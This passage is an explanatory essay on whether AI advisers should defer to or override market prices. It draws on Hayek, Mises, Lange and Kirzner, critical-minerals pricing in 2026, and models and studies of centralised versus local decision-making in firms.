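# Should AI Advisers Defer to Market Prices or Override Them?

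## What is a price signal, and what does it mean to defer to one or override it?

A price signal is what an observer can learn from a market price about scarcity, expectations, or what buyers are willing to pay. The best-known illustration comes from *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay in which the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning. When tin becomes scarce somewhere in the world, its price rises and the people who use it cut back. Hardly any of them know whether a mine has failed or somebody has found a new use for the metal, and Hayek thought they didn't need to know.

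Governments and firms now ask AI systems for advice on matters that prices used to settle. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration planned to use a Pentagon AI program to help set reference prices for germanium, gallium, antimony and tungsten. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the program in 2023 as Open Price Exploration for National Security, or OPEN. Its goal is to calculate what a metal should cost, given labour, processing and other inputs, excluding the effects of alleged Chinese market manipulation. Payne and Scheyder (2026) reported in *Trump’s critical minerals pricing plan faces skeptical G7, divided industry* that European allies opposed a pricing system developed by Washington. Nicola Beer of the European Investment Bank told them she would prefer an index "based on real deals in the European market".

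An adviser here is an AI system that recommends an allocation or a price to the person or body making the decision. It defers to the market price when it lets that price determine its recommendation, even where its own model disagrees. It overrides the market price when it recommends a different allocation or price from the one the market price implies.

### How a price forms

Suppose a metal trades at 100 dollars a kilogram, and a mine that supplied 6% of the world's output closes. Over the next week or so, the price climbs to 130 dollars. The adviser has access to the price but has no information about the mine.

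Many people who each know a little drive the price up. The smelter that used to buy from the mine now calls other suppliers and offers more. Those suppliers notice the extra calls and raise their quotes. Some buyers give up at 110, others at 120, and a few scrap dealers find it profitable to sort material they used to throw away. The price stops rising when the amount people want to buy matches the amount others are willing to sell.

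How far the price has to rise depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react. If each 1% rise closes a gap of 0.2% of world supply, as buyers cut back and sellers produce more, a 6% gap needs a rise of 6 ÷ 0.2, or 30%. It is harder to work out the gap from the price. If each 1% rise closes a gap of 0.5% instead, the same 30% rise points to a shortfall of 15%. A jump in demand with every mine still open could also cause that rise. So the adviser learns that the metal has become harder to get, but the price alone does not show by how much, or why. This hardly matters to a tin user deciding whether to economise this month, but it matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to build a smelter, because the price in the first week does not show whether the cause is a strike or an exhausted ore body.

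The rise is also an incentive. The economics blog Angry Bear, in *Hayek on The Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), treats this as half of Hayek's point: prices carry information about relative scarcity and also give people a reason to respond to it. An adviser's estimate provides only information unless somebody is prepared to trade at it. For example, a forecast of 130 earns the scrap dealer nothing unless a buyer pays that price.

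### Scarcity now, scarcity later, and willingness to pay

A price can reflect present scarcity, expectations of the future, and willingness to pay, all combined in a single number. An adviser can have good reason to trust the price as a guide to one of these and distrust it as a guide to another.

Zinc in the summer of 2026 is a fairly clear case of present scarcity. The Northern Miner's *Zinc price jumps to 4-year high* (2026) reported that zinc had reached its highest price on the London Metal Exchange since June 2022, while warehouse stocks fell to multi-year lows and mines cut supply.

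Cobalt prices rose that November for a different reason. The Democratic Republic of Congo supplies roughly three-quarters of the world's cobalt, and on 23 November its regulator announced an export ban to begin a week later. Within days the price had jumped by 33%, according to The Northern Miner's *Cobalt price jumps 33% ahead of Congo export ban* (2026). There was no shortage yet. The regulator said the ban was a response to oversupply and complained of rising inventories, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026). Cargo already on its way would also keep arriving for some time. Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026) put the usual journey to China through the port of Durban at about two months. Most of the price rise must therefore have reflected traders' guesses about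 the following year.

Such guesses affect today's price through storage. If traders expect the metal in the running example to sell for 145 in six months, and storage and borrowing cost 15, they will pay up to 130 for it now. Their buying takes metal off the market and raises today's price, even if no factory has run short yet. The mine closure could raise the price this way while the mine's last shipments are still at sea.

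An adviser that sees only the price cannot tell the two stories apart. Warehouse figures help, because current scarcity tends to empty warehouses while expected scarcity tends to fill them. *The Informational Role of Spot Prices and Inventories* (2014) models this problem. Some traders in the model have information about the future. The others, like an adviser that has never heard of the mine, use physical stocks and the spot price (the price for immediate delivery) to infer what the informed traders expect. How much they can learn depends on storage costs, the size of unexpected shocks and the number of informed traders. Passive investors, who hold positions without a view on where the price is going, make the inference harder.

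The mixture is often hard to separate. Els (2026), in *Copper price nearing US record as premium doubles, Shanghai stockpiles drop 82%*, attributed a July surge in copper prices both to a tightening physical market in China and to traders' renewed bets on what Washington would do. Expectations can also be wrong. Cobalt traders began 2026 with high hopes for Congo's export quotas, but Shanghai Metals Market's *Expectations vs Fundamentals* (2026) described the first half of the year as a disappointment in which prices gradually fell.

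An adviser can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate price. Sockin and Xiong (2015), in *Informational Frictions and Commodity Markets*, model manufacturers who treat commodity prices as a sign of how strong the world economy is. Noise from supply shocks and from futures trading (contracts for later delivery) therefore affects the manufacturers' own demand. In the closed-mine example, an adviser that mistook the 30% rise for a sign of booming demand might tell its client to expand production just when the metal had become scarcer.

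Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give for something. It depends on the buyer's need, the buyer's budget, and how much of the final product's cost comes from the metal. The International Energy Agency calculated, in *Policy pathways* (2026), that tripling rare earth prices would raise the cost of a car by just 0.1%. A carmaker can therefore keep buying at the higher price, which shows very little about how urgently anyone needs the car. A rural clinic with a fixed budget, which wants the metal in the example for a vaccine refrigerator, might stop buying at 110. In the market, its exit looks the same as that of a hobbyist who lost interest. An adviser to a health ministry could reasonably accept 130 as good evidence that the metal is scarce without treating it as a ranking of who should get the metal.

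### The degrees between deferring and overriding

Suppose the adviser's client is a manufacturer that uses the metal but could retool its factory for a substitute. Retooling takes a while and commits the firm to the substitute for a year. The substitute costs the equivalent of 120 dollars a kilogram. Sellers quote 130 dollars for the metal, both today and for delivery over the coming year. The adviser's model, which doesn't account for the mine closure, estimates 100 dollars.

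The manufacturer pays 130 for anything it buys this afternoon, regardless of the model's output, but the adviser can affect the decision about the year. One simple way to describe the adviser's options is by how much weight it puts on the market price, with the rest going to the model.

| What the adviser does | Figure it works with | Its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the price | 130 | Retool |
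| Adjusts it slightly (nine-tenths price, one-tenth model) | 127 | Retool |
| Uses it as one input (half and half) | 115 | Keep the metal |
| Ignores it | 100 | Keep the metal |
| Changes the rules that produce it | Whatever price the new rules yield | Depends on the new price |

The advice changes when the adviser gives the price less than two-thirds of the weight. Above that point, the adviser disagrees with the market but still defers in practice, because the price determines what the client does. Below two-thirds, it overrides the price, even though it may still give the price half the weight. The right weight depends on how well the model and the market have each predicted in the past.

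Overriding the market price carries a risk that copying it does not. Suppose the adviser trusts its estimate of 100 enough to tell the manufacturer to sell its spare stock at 105, for an apparent small profit. Buyers who know about the mine will quickly take all of it. This is adverse selection, the tendency of better-informed people to accept mainly the offers that are bad for the party making them. If the metal really were worth 100, few informed buyers would have wanted it at 105.

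Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row covers actions that alter the price instead of interpreting it. A government might ban exports, build a reserve, cap the price, or tax imports priced below a chosen level. The American plan is an example. As Vice President JD Vance proposed it, "adjustable tariffs" would hold up the reference prices, so OPEN's output would become part of the conditions under which people trade. Beer's index would also change the rules, but to produce a price that people could then defer to.

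### Firms that take a price and governments that move it

Economists call a firm a price taker when it is too small to affect the price it pays. The manufacturer in the example is a price taker, so its decision about retooling doesn't change the price of the metal. If its adviser is wrong, the firm bears most of the loss and finds out fairly soon.

Some governments are far too large for that description. Congo deliberately cut its cobalt exports to 61,441 tons in the first nine months of 2026, from more than 145,000 in the same period of 2024, according to MiningMX. Prices rallied after each of its earlier interventions and later fell back. Big buyers can also move prices. Defence firms warned in October that a planned $12 billion American reserve might raise the price of scarce materials, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026).

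This changes how much a body can learn from a price signal. If an adviser to Congo's mining ministry saw cobalt rise 33% and concluded that the world was suddenly short of it, the adviser would mostly be seeing the effect of the ministry's own announcement. A government can also make its adviser's figure come true, at least inside its borders, by enforcing it. The market price is then no longer an independent check on the figure.

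Externalities give governments, but not usually firms, a reason to depart from prices. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a trade and so is missing from its price. If the closed mine had been poisoning a river, the old price of 100 left out the harm to people downstream, and further trading would not have corrected the omission.

They are also under pressure from people with a stake in the computed number. Oliver Friesen, whose company is developing two tungsten mines in Nevada, told Reuters that he knows roughly what US tungsten production costs and would want any reference price to be higher. A reference price for antimony could raise the profits of American mine developers, but also the costs of carmakers, who use the metal in adhesives. Sidhu (2026) objected to the whole approach in *Undermining the Market*, an opinion piece for the free-market Foundation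 for Economic Education, arguing that the G7 had declared that mineral supply chains should follow market principles and then endorsed measures that would put governments in charge. That objection seems too broad, since an index of real deals is also a government-backed measure and would make prices easier to trust.

### Which is wrong, and about what?

When the model and the price disagree, which is more likely to be wrong, and about what?

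The metal example shows why the second half of the question is needed. An adviser ought to defer to the price on present scarcity, because some bidders know that the mine has closed and the model has no record of it. It is less clear whether the adviser should defer on scarcity over the coming year. If the mine has shut for a three-week strike and traders have panicked, a model that had learned from many past closures could forecast better than they did. On who should get the metal, the price reflects what buyers can afford as well as what they need, and the model has nothing to add unless someone has given it information about needs. An adviser could therefore defer to the price on present scarcity and override it on who should get the metal without contradicting itself.

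Deciding whether to defer is hard in practice because a model that is missing a mine and a market that is overreacting can each produce the same 30-dollar gap between the model's estimate and the market price. More confidence in the model does not help the adviser tell the two cases apart, since that confidence comes from data that would also be missing the mine.

Some goods hardly have a market price to disagree with. Li (2026), in *AI Reconstructs Critical Minerals Pricing*, describes OPEN's core task as generating prices for commodities that no exchange prices. In its announcement, *Increasing Transparency in Critical Materials Price, Supply, and Demand Forecasts* (2023), DARPA ruled out predicting the prices of publicly traded assets. Many of these metals are sold in private deals linked to Chinese prices, and manufacturers struggle to judge whether those prices reflect supply and demand.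 A Chinese antimony price may well match what a buyer pays this month but not reflect what it costs to keep a mine open outside China. OPEN's cost-based figure could reflect that cost accurately but misstate what the buyer pays.

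## Why did Hayek think a central adviser could not have the knowledge that prices use?

OPEN calculates its figure for a metal from the costs of labour, processing and other inputs. Most of those costs are market prices. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920) argued that nobody could do such a calculation without market prices. He imagined a state that owned every mine, factory and machine, and asked how its officials could tell whether they were using them well.

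People in this imagined state still trade consumer goods. If smokers swap one cigar for five cigarettes, officials can see how much people value each. But the state owns all the blast furnaces, so nobody buys them and they have no price. Suppose the officials are considering a new railway. It would make some goods cheaper to transport, but building it would use iron, coal, machinery and labour. To find out whether the savings outweigh the costs, they have to express all of these in one unit, and Mises thought only market prices could provide it. The one exception he allowed was an economy in which nothing ever changed, where planners could in theory keep repeating the arrangements they had inherited from the market.

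The Polish economist Oskar Lange (1936) replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* that a socialist state could find the missing prices itself by trial and error. A central board would announce a price for every input, and the managers of state firms would look for the cheapest way to produce at those prices. The board would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus.

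Lange's method is a good answer to Mises, and it would work on the metal whose mine closed. At the old price of 100 dollars, the board sees a shortage of 6%. It raises the price to 110, and the shortage falls to 4%. At 120 the shortage is 2%, and at 130 it is gone. The board has found the market price without knowing that the mine closed, just as Hayek's tin users economise without knowing why tin is scarce.

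Hayek's 1945 essay asked where the numbers needed to calculate the best allocation of resources would come from. He granted that anyone with all the relevant information could work out that allocation by logic alone, but he objected that nobody ever has all of it. Lange, by contrast, had been treating allocation as much the same problem under capitalism and socialism. Kowalik (2018) notes that the textbook Lange began early in 1945 was to have no chapter on socialism, only one on the ideal allocation of resources.

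Hayek's objection combines several claims that people often treat as one. Useful knowledge is spread among many people, they cannot put some of it into words, and it goes out of date. Some of it does not exist until somebody tries something. More data and computing power would help a great deal with some of these problems and very little with others.

### Many people each know a little

Hayek's examples are mostly modest. A shipper makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise travel half empty. Someone else knows of an idle machine, or of a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. Official statistics omit such details because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality and location. A table might show 500 tonnes of a metal in warehouses when one trader knows that 40 of those tonnes are too impure for her customers.

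Databases can now hold much of the knowledge that Hayek thought a central adviser would lack. He wrote when statistics meant printed totals, but a database can record the purity and location of every crate. A shipping line can also log the free space on each vessel, which Hayek's shipper kept in his head.

Making people report honestly is harder. A factory manager who wants an easy target has a reason to understate what the factory can produce, and a faster computer does not make that report accurate. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Hayek raised this objection to Lange's scheme, asking what would motivate the managers and stop them from cheating.

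A planner may also not know what to ask for. Kirzner (1984), in *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*, considers the suggestion that knowledge is just another scarce resource, which a planner can search for as long as the search is worth the effort. He gives the example of a man hunting for someone's telephone number, who may not realise that the number is on a list beside his own phone, that the person is in the same room, or that he should be calling someone else. The man can plan a search only for information he knows he lacks, and a central planner faces the same problem with a whole economy.

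Kirzner's argument is weaker against a machine that can read everything it can access without deciding in advance what matters. Such a machine would find the number on the list, but it could learn who was in the room only if there was a recording of the room.

### People cannot put some of it into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully state. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with a cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and who may even hold a wrong theory about it. The paper extends the idea to recognition with the case of the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold but recognised him in a film of Gold walking about.

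An expert like this cannot put what they know into a planner's questionnaire. Hayek (2002) makes the same point about work in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English translation of a 1968 lecture. He says people could not describe many of their skills in detail to a government agency.

But Polanyi's claim is about what people can put into words, and a machine may learn from watching them instead. Two of his other examples are recognising faces and identifying insects, and machines now do both from photographs. He thought a student could learn to identify species only by practising under a teacher, and a machine that trains on labelled pictures learns in a loosely similar way. So more data can answer much of this claim, if it records what the experts saw and how things turned out, not just what they said. This is partly why the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig think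 AI could erode the advantages of decentralisation.

In a later remark that Kirzner cites, Hayek said that people discover what they know, or can find out, only when they face a problem it would help to solve. The scrap dealer in the metal example probably could not say beforehand how much he would recover at 130 dollars, because he has never had a reason to sort that pile. A camera in his yard would not record the answer either. A model could estimate it from what dealers did in earlier price rises, though the estimate would be less reliable if the price had never been that high before.

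### Some of it goes out of date

Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change, and that economists underestimated how much changes because they studied totals. Totals look steady because people keep adjusting, as when one supplier fails to deliver and another steps in at once. Even a large mechanised plant unexpectedly needs things like roof tiles and stationery, and counts on being able to buy them. A board working from last month's reports would miss most of these changes and adjustments.

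Faster computers and live data are a better answer to this claim than to any of the others. With a data feed from the closed mine, the adviser could have learned of the closure before the price had finished rising, although somebody would first have had to think of connecting the feed.

Prices can also be out of date. Lange pointed to cobweb cycles, in which farmers respond to a high price by planting more. The extra crops reach the market together, the price collapses, and the farmers plant too little. Hayek conceded that the price system works less well as prices become more rigid. An adviser with current sales figures may well be a better guide to this week's scarcity than a price that two firms fixed by contract six months ago.

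### Some of it does not exist until somebody tries

A planner with perfect records of everything people know today would still lack what firms learn by competing. In his 1968 lecture, Hayek observed that nobody would hold a race if they knew in advance who would win. Competition among firms is likewise worth having only because nobody knows how it will turn out. Hayek argued that firms have to compete to find out which goods are scarce, and even which things count as goods, whereas economists usually start from a given list of scarce goods.

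More data cannot supply the result of a trial that nobody has run. Computing power can help people choose what to try, which might save a lot of money, but somebody still has to make the product and offer it for sale. The need for trials is a weaker argument for private ownership than it looks, since a state could also open ten kinds of shop and keep the ones that attracted customers. But private owners have a stronger reason to close the shops that fail, because they are losing their own money.

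Kirzner explains that when buyers and sellers have failed to coordinate, some prices are wrong, and whoever notices a wrong price can profit from it. He calls the people who notice alert entrepreneurs. The chance of profit draws their attention to something that they and everyone else had overlooked, so they are not searching for a fact they already know is missing.

Hayek admitted that nobody can measure how well competition discovers useful facts, because that would require a list of the facts there were to discover. He relied instead on the history of civilisation, which he thought showed that societies using competition discover more than others. That broad comparison seems plausible, but an adviser can't use it to judge a particular market.

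### Lange's electronic computer

Lange returned to the debate in the 1960s in *The Computer and the Market*. He said that if he were rewriting his reply to Hayek, he would simply ask what the trouble was, since an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second. To him, the market now looked like "a computing device of the preelectronic age".

He had in mind an older objection, which he attributed to Hayek and Lionel Robbins, that nobody could in practice solve thousands of equations at once. In his foreword to Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev recalled a quip by Nikolai Fedorenko, another Soviet economist, that even with computers, planners would need 30,000 years to draw up one complete and balanced annual plan. Computers have since become far more than 30,000 times faster, so the objection largely no longer holds.

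Lange's machine could also help keep up with change by solving the equations again whenever new figures arrived, but it would not help obtain those figures. If managers misreport what they know or cannot describe it, the equations will be wrong, and solving them quickly and correctly will not fix them. Learning from recordings of skilled people is a different use of computers from the one Lange described.

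He did see that some of the figures do not exist yet. He wrote that the television industry created the demand for television sets, not the other way round. Hayek took the unpredictability of new products as a reason to rely on competition, but Lange drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Because present prices reflect present conditions, Lange wanted planners to take long-term investment out of the market and guide it with shadow prices, which are calculated values for scarce resources within a plan. But a planner can calculate those only after deciding what the plan should maximise and what the future constraints will be. In 1930 that would have meant guessing how much people would want television.

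Lange was right that today's price of glass is little help in judging the value of an industry that nobody has built. Despite his remark about the market, he also thought that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer, and that computed forecasts for consumer goods would need to be confirmed in the actual market.

### The bank manager and the Walkman

The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* applies Hayek's case to AI. It argues that much of the relevant knowledge is tacit or does not exist yet, so optimists are wrong to treat the problem as one of collecting and processing information.

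The essay's main example of tacit knowledge is a bank manager whose customer, a local business owner, asks for more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and the contrast with earlier meetings, but she could not list these cues. The essay admits that people once said similar things about driving, quoting Polanyi as an example, and that self-driving cars now work well. It replies that driving is mostly a matter of seeing things and moving in response, whereas the manager uses years of experience to interpret another person's intentions. Training data would also leave out the handshake and some of the pauses, because someone had already chosen what to record.

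The differences between lending and driving do not show that a machine must be worse at lending. Loans have outcomes too, so a bank can record which customers repaid and compare the manager's judgments with a model's. The model is at a disadvantage, perhaps a large one, because it lacks what the manager learns from a handshake, but she also lacks information, such as the accounts of her customer's biggest supplier. The result might well differ between a village shop and a large manufacturer. The essay rightly adds that the manager learns things by choosing her questions, though it allows that an AI system dealing with clients might develop its own way of probing.

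The essay also treats all of Hayek's knowledge of time and place as tacit, though much of it can be put into words. The shipper can say in one sentence that a steamer is half empty, and the farmer in one of the essay's own examples can say that a field drains poorly in its southeast corner. A planner may never hear about the field, but that is because the knowledge is dispersed, and a cheap moisture sensor could solve the problem.

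The essay's example of knowledge that does not exist yet is the Walkman. Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, launched it in 1979 against objections from the rest of the company. Sony's surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record. More such surveys would presumably have repeated the error, since they asked people about a habit nobody had formed.

But Morita had the idea after noticing people carrying large stereos to the beach and listening to music in their cars. A system with enough observations like these could have suggested a portable player, so the essay goes too far in claiming that he was not recognising patterns in richer data. No system in 1978 could have had the Walkman's sales record, though. The Walkman is also a single success, chosen in hindsight, so it doesn't show how often executives who overrule their market research are wrong.

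The Cosmos Institute retells a story of Kirzner's in which a mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her teething child. The toy is marbles in a clear plastic container, and she could have made one at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had not thought of acting on them. This seems a poor example of something computers cannot do, because an assistant that knew what was in her kitchen could have gone through the possible combinations and suggested the toy.

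Some of the essay's remarks about AI reflect an earlier stage of its development. The essay says that AI excels at chess but falters in complex social reasoning games, and that only people invent the concepts needed to make sense of the world. By late 2026, AI systems could out-argue skilled human persuaders and had proved famous mathematical conjectures, in some cases with constructions that specialists found entirely new. These achievements are not the same as judging a borrower or inventing a Walkman, but together they make it hard to treat social skill and original ideas as permanently human. The essay's point that ideas need to be tried out has held up better, since only customers could show whether the Walkman was worth making, even though a computer can check a proof as soon as it is written down.

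### A useful price can still be wrong

Prices draw on knowledge a planner lacks, but any particular price may still be wrong. Hayek said that people probably never adjust to prices perfectly, but he was impressed that so many people in the tin market moved in the right direction.

Kirzner goes further, arguing that to say prices accurately convey everyone's knowledge is to assume that the market has already brought everyone's plans into line, which is what needs explaining. In his account, the market brings plans into line largely through wrong prices, because they offer the profits that attract entrepreneurs. An adviser therefore cannot cite Kirzner as a reason to believe today's price.

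Even a well-functioning market leaves out some things people value. Mises gave the example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall. The builder's accounts include lost tourist revenue but not the waterfall's beauty, and Mises thought it perfectly rational to give up the project to preserve that beauty. Hayek agreed that markets do not in general satisfy the needs most people consider more important before the less important ones. Discoveries made through competition can also do harm. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) argues that innovation has inherently unpredictable consequences, so its benefits cannot justify an absolute rejection of redistribution or environmental concerns.

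In *Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm* (2017), Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi accept Hayek's picture of the market as a kind of algorithm that processes information no participant has in full, but they deny that his free-market policies follow from it. They argue that because prices are informative, traders try to work out from price movements what other traders know. If enough of them take a rise as good news and buy, they push the price up further, and the next group takes that as even better news, which can make markets unstable.

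## Can AI now gather and process local knowledge?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the strongest case that AI can gather and process local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think Hayek's argument rested on two limits. People could not pass on much of their useful knowledge, and no single mind could have processed all of it anyway. They argue that AI loosens both limits, which makes central control more practical and often more efficient. They mean "transformative AI", which can do all the cognitive work people can do, so their conclusions apply to more capable systems than those of 2025.

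### Two cafés and a headquarters

Their model has two local managers and a headquarters. In one of their examples, the managers run cafés in the same franchise. The parties first agree on who will own assets such as the premises and ovens. Then each puts in effort that no contract can specify. A manager might spend her evenings finding out what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, the parties produce something together and divide the proceeds.

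The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds when they join one at a time, in every possible order. In the model, the managers cannot team up without headquarters, so a manager who joins before headquarters adds only what she could earn alone. This happens in half of the possible orders. She can earn something alone only if she owns her café, so a manager who doesn't own hers has less reason to spend her evenings learning local tastes.

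The model has two more quantities. Local autonomy, *a*, is the share, from 0 to 1, of her effort's value that a manager could realise without headquarters. The coordination gain is the factor by which the value of her effort rises when headquarters directs both cafés together, perhaps by moving staff and pastries between them.

Suppose one more evening of learning would add 60 dollars to what the manager and headquarters could earn from her café, and that *a* is 0.4, so she could earn 24 of those dollars alone. The Shapley rule gives a weight of one-sixth to what she and headquarters add as a pair and one-half to what she adds alone. If she owns the café, her reward for the evening is 60/6 + 24/2, or 22 dollars. (She also gets a third of what the evening adds when all three parties work together, but that is the same whoever owns the café.)

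Now suppose headquarters owns both cafés but the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred. In this model a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge, so when headquarters deals with one manager alone, the other café stands idle and there is nothing to coordinate. The manager's reward falls to 60/6, or 10 dollars, while headquarters has no more reason to invest than before. Local ownership is therefore better whatever the coordination gain. Hayek reached the same conclusion, but he mostly considered who could use local knowledge, while the model's result depends on who has a reason to acquire it.

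If the knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can own both the cafés and what the managers know about them. The manager's reward is then 10 dollars multiplied by the coordination gain, which is more than 22 dollars once the gain exceeds 2.2. In general, the gain has to exceed 1 + 3*a*. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns everything, so above this threshold all three parties invest more and central ownership is better. Below the threshold, central ownership may still be better, depending on how much headquarters' own investment matters.

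Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make much more knowledge transferable. It can make old records searchable and extract unspoken know-how from recordings of skilled people at work. It also finds patterns that nobody on the spot knew about, for example in fraud detection. They argue that a system with detailed sales data can now have more information than a local shopkeeper about Hayek's examples of local knowledge, such as half-empty journeys and surplus stocks.

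### Ten cafés

Headquarters may be able to obtain everyone's knowledge and still be unable to use it all. To capture this, the model has a version with *N* cafés in which headquarters can process only *K* of them. Central ownership is better if the coordination gain exceeds

(*N*/*K*) × (1 + *a*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten cafés and *a* at 0.4, the second bracket is 1 + 0.4 × 11/9, or about 1.49. If headquarters can process information from all ten cafés, the threshold is also about 1.49. If it can process information from only five, *N*/*K* is 2 and the threshold doubles to about 2.98, because headquarters would own five cafés that it cannot coordinate, and their managers would have lost the income they could have earned alone.

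AI raises *K* because models can read more at once, look up what they need in large databases, and do both more cheaply. A firm whose coordination gain is 2 would be below the threshold if *K* were 5 and well above it if *K* were 10.

The formula depends on strong simplifications. It assumes that all the cafés are alike and that coordinating a café with one other is worth as much as coordinating it with nine. The model also assumes that headquarters receives accurate knowledge once that knowledge is transferable, but a manager who expects to lose control of her café might withhold some of it.

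### Shops that headquarters runs

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig look at whether decisions have been moving to the centre, and they find most of their evidence in retail. They do not estimate the coordination gain or local autonomy for any real firm.

In the 1980s Mrs Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to promote, and when to call in extra staff or hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. In 1991 it launched software that generated restocking orders for each store, and central managers chose what the stores would sell.

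Retail in the United States has also become more concentrated. The four largest firms had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017.

Mrs Fields and Walmart are good evidence that a firm can centralise decisions about baking and stock, even with computers far weaker than today's. The concentration figures are weaker evidence, because they measure how large firms are, not who makes decisions inside them. A chain can own hundreds of shops and still let each manager order the stock.

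The government-owned Liquor Control Board of Ontario is a chain of this kind. Its headquarters suggests how much to order, but the managers of its 634 shops decide. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (Aguirregabiria and Guiton, 2023) uses two years of daily records to simulate what would happen if headquarters decided instead. Headquarters works from week-old sales figures, whereas a manager can look at the shelves. But managers differ a lot in how they order, and factors such as a shop's size and location explain less than half of the differences. The rest is partly related to the managers' education and experience.

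In the simulation, central control reduced ordering and storage costs by 23% on average. The median shop saved only 3.7%, so a minority of badly run shops must account for much of the saving. The week's delay in the data cancelled nearly all the benefit, and profit rose by just 2%, or $34 million a year.

Live sales data would presumably remove most of that delay, and central control would then gain much more than 2%. However, the 23% figure is based on the assumption that unexplained differences between managers are mistakes. If some managers order in unusual ways because they know the stockroom is damp or deliveries often come late, the true saving is smaller.

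At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm already sets discounts by default, and managers who specialise in a type of clothing can overrule it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that blocked some of the managers' changes at random. The larger experiment covered about 650,000 products, and blocking every change had no significant effect on profit.

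Some of the managers' changes still helped. Before the experiments, the company's software had ranked the changes by comparing the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. Blocking the better-ranked half reduced profit. In the smaller experiment, which included only the worse-ranked half, blocking the changes raised profit substantially. The managers follow fashion trends that the algorithm may miss, but they apply the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can vary it. Zalando would probably do best by using its central software to predict which of the managers' changes will help, and letting them overrule the algorithm only in those cases.

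### Knowledge can also move outward

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several reasons why decisions might stay local. Some knowledge is hard to record, especially knowledge about rare cases, where a model has few examples to learn from. Distance can also delay communication so much that some decisions have to be made on site. A signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make some decisions itself. Laws on competition, privacy and professional licensing can keep decisions separate even where combining them would be cheaper.

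Aguirregabiria and Guiton also accept that local control may work better in turbulent times. They cite a study of firms in 11 countries by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, which found that firms that delegated more power to plant managers did better in the Great Recession. This fits Hayek's emphasis on change. It also suggests that a firm could do well under central control for years and then find in a crisis that nobody in its branches is used to making decisions.

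In slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) ask whether AI will help people at the edges of an organisation as much as those at its centre. They answer "maybe", but point to evidence that a single AI agent often outperforms a team of agents. That evidence seems only loosely relevant, because a team of agents working on one task is quite different from a thousand café owners who each use AI to run their own business.

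The economist Avi Goldfarb pressed this point in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, his published comment on the paper. He argues that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, such as knowledge of marketing and supply chains, is at headquarters, while the manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock about as well as a chain does, and might no longer need the chain.

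In the model, Goldfarb's objection is a rise in local autonomy. In the ten-café example, with a headquarters that can process all ten, if AI doubles *a* from 0.4 to 0.8, the threshold for central ownership rises from 1.49 to 1.98, so a firm with a coordination gain of 1.7 would no longer meet it. AI can therefore lower the threshold by increasing what headquarters can process and raise it by increasing what managers can do alone.

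The first effect is larger for a headquarters that could previously process only five of the ten cafés. Even if *a* reached 1, the threshold would be 2.22, below the 2.98 it started from. But a firm that could already process all its branches gets only the second effect. Walmart may have been close to that point on restocking since the 1990s, so further advances in AI might help its small competitors more than its head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that headquarters' knowledge can move outward, but they expect coordination to favour the centre wherever branches depend heavily on one another.

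Older technology shifted decisions both toward and away from local staff. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues studied firms in the United States and seven European countries in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*. Software that gave plant managers and workers better information was associated with more autonomy for them, while data networks, which ease communication with head office, were associated with less. AI can serve both purposes, giving a café manager a forecast or headquarters a report on that manager. Whether it increases or reduces local autonomy will probably depend on which of these uses firms pay for, which the model does not predict.

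Centralising knowledge may also discourage people from producing more of it. The manager who loses her café in the model has less reason to learn about her neighbourhood, and an AI system that has absorbed everything she knew will slowly go out of date. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) describe a related danger in a theoretical model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. When AI advice becomes accurate enough, people may put so little effort into learning that the general knowledge they used to produce disappears. More accurate advice can then leave everyone worse off, but better ways of pooling what people have learned always help in their model. The collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply in response to good advice, and whether they do is an empirical question.

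### From a firm to an economy

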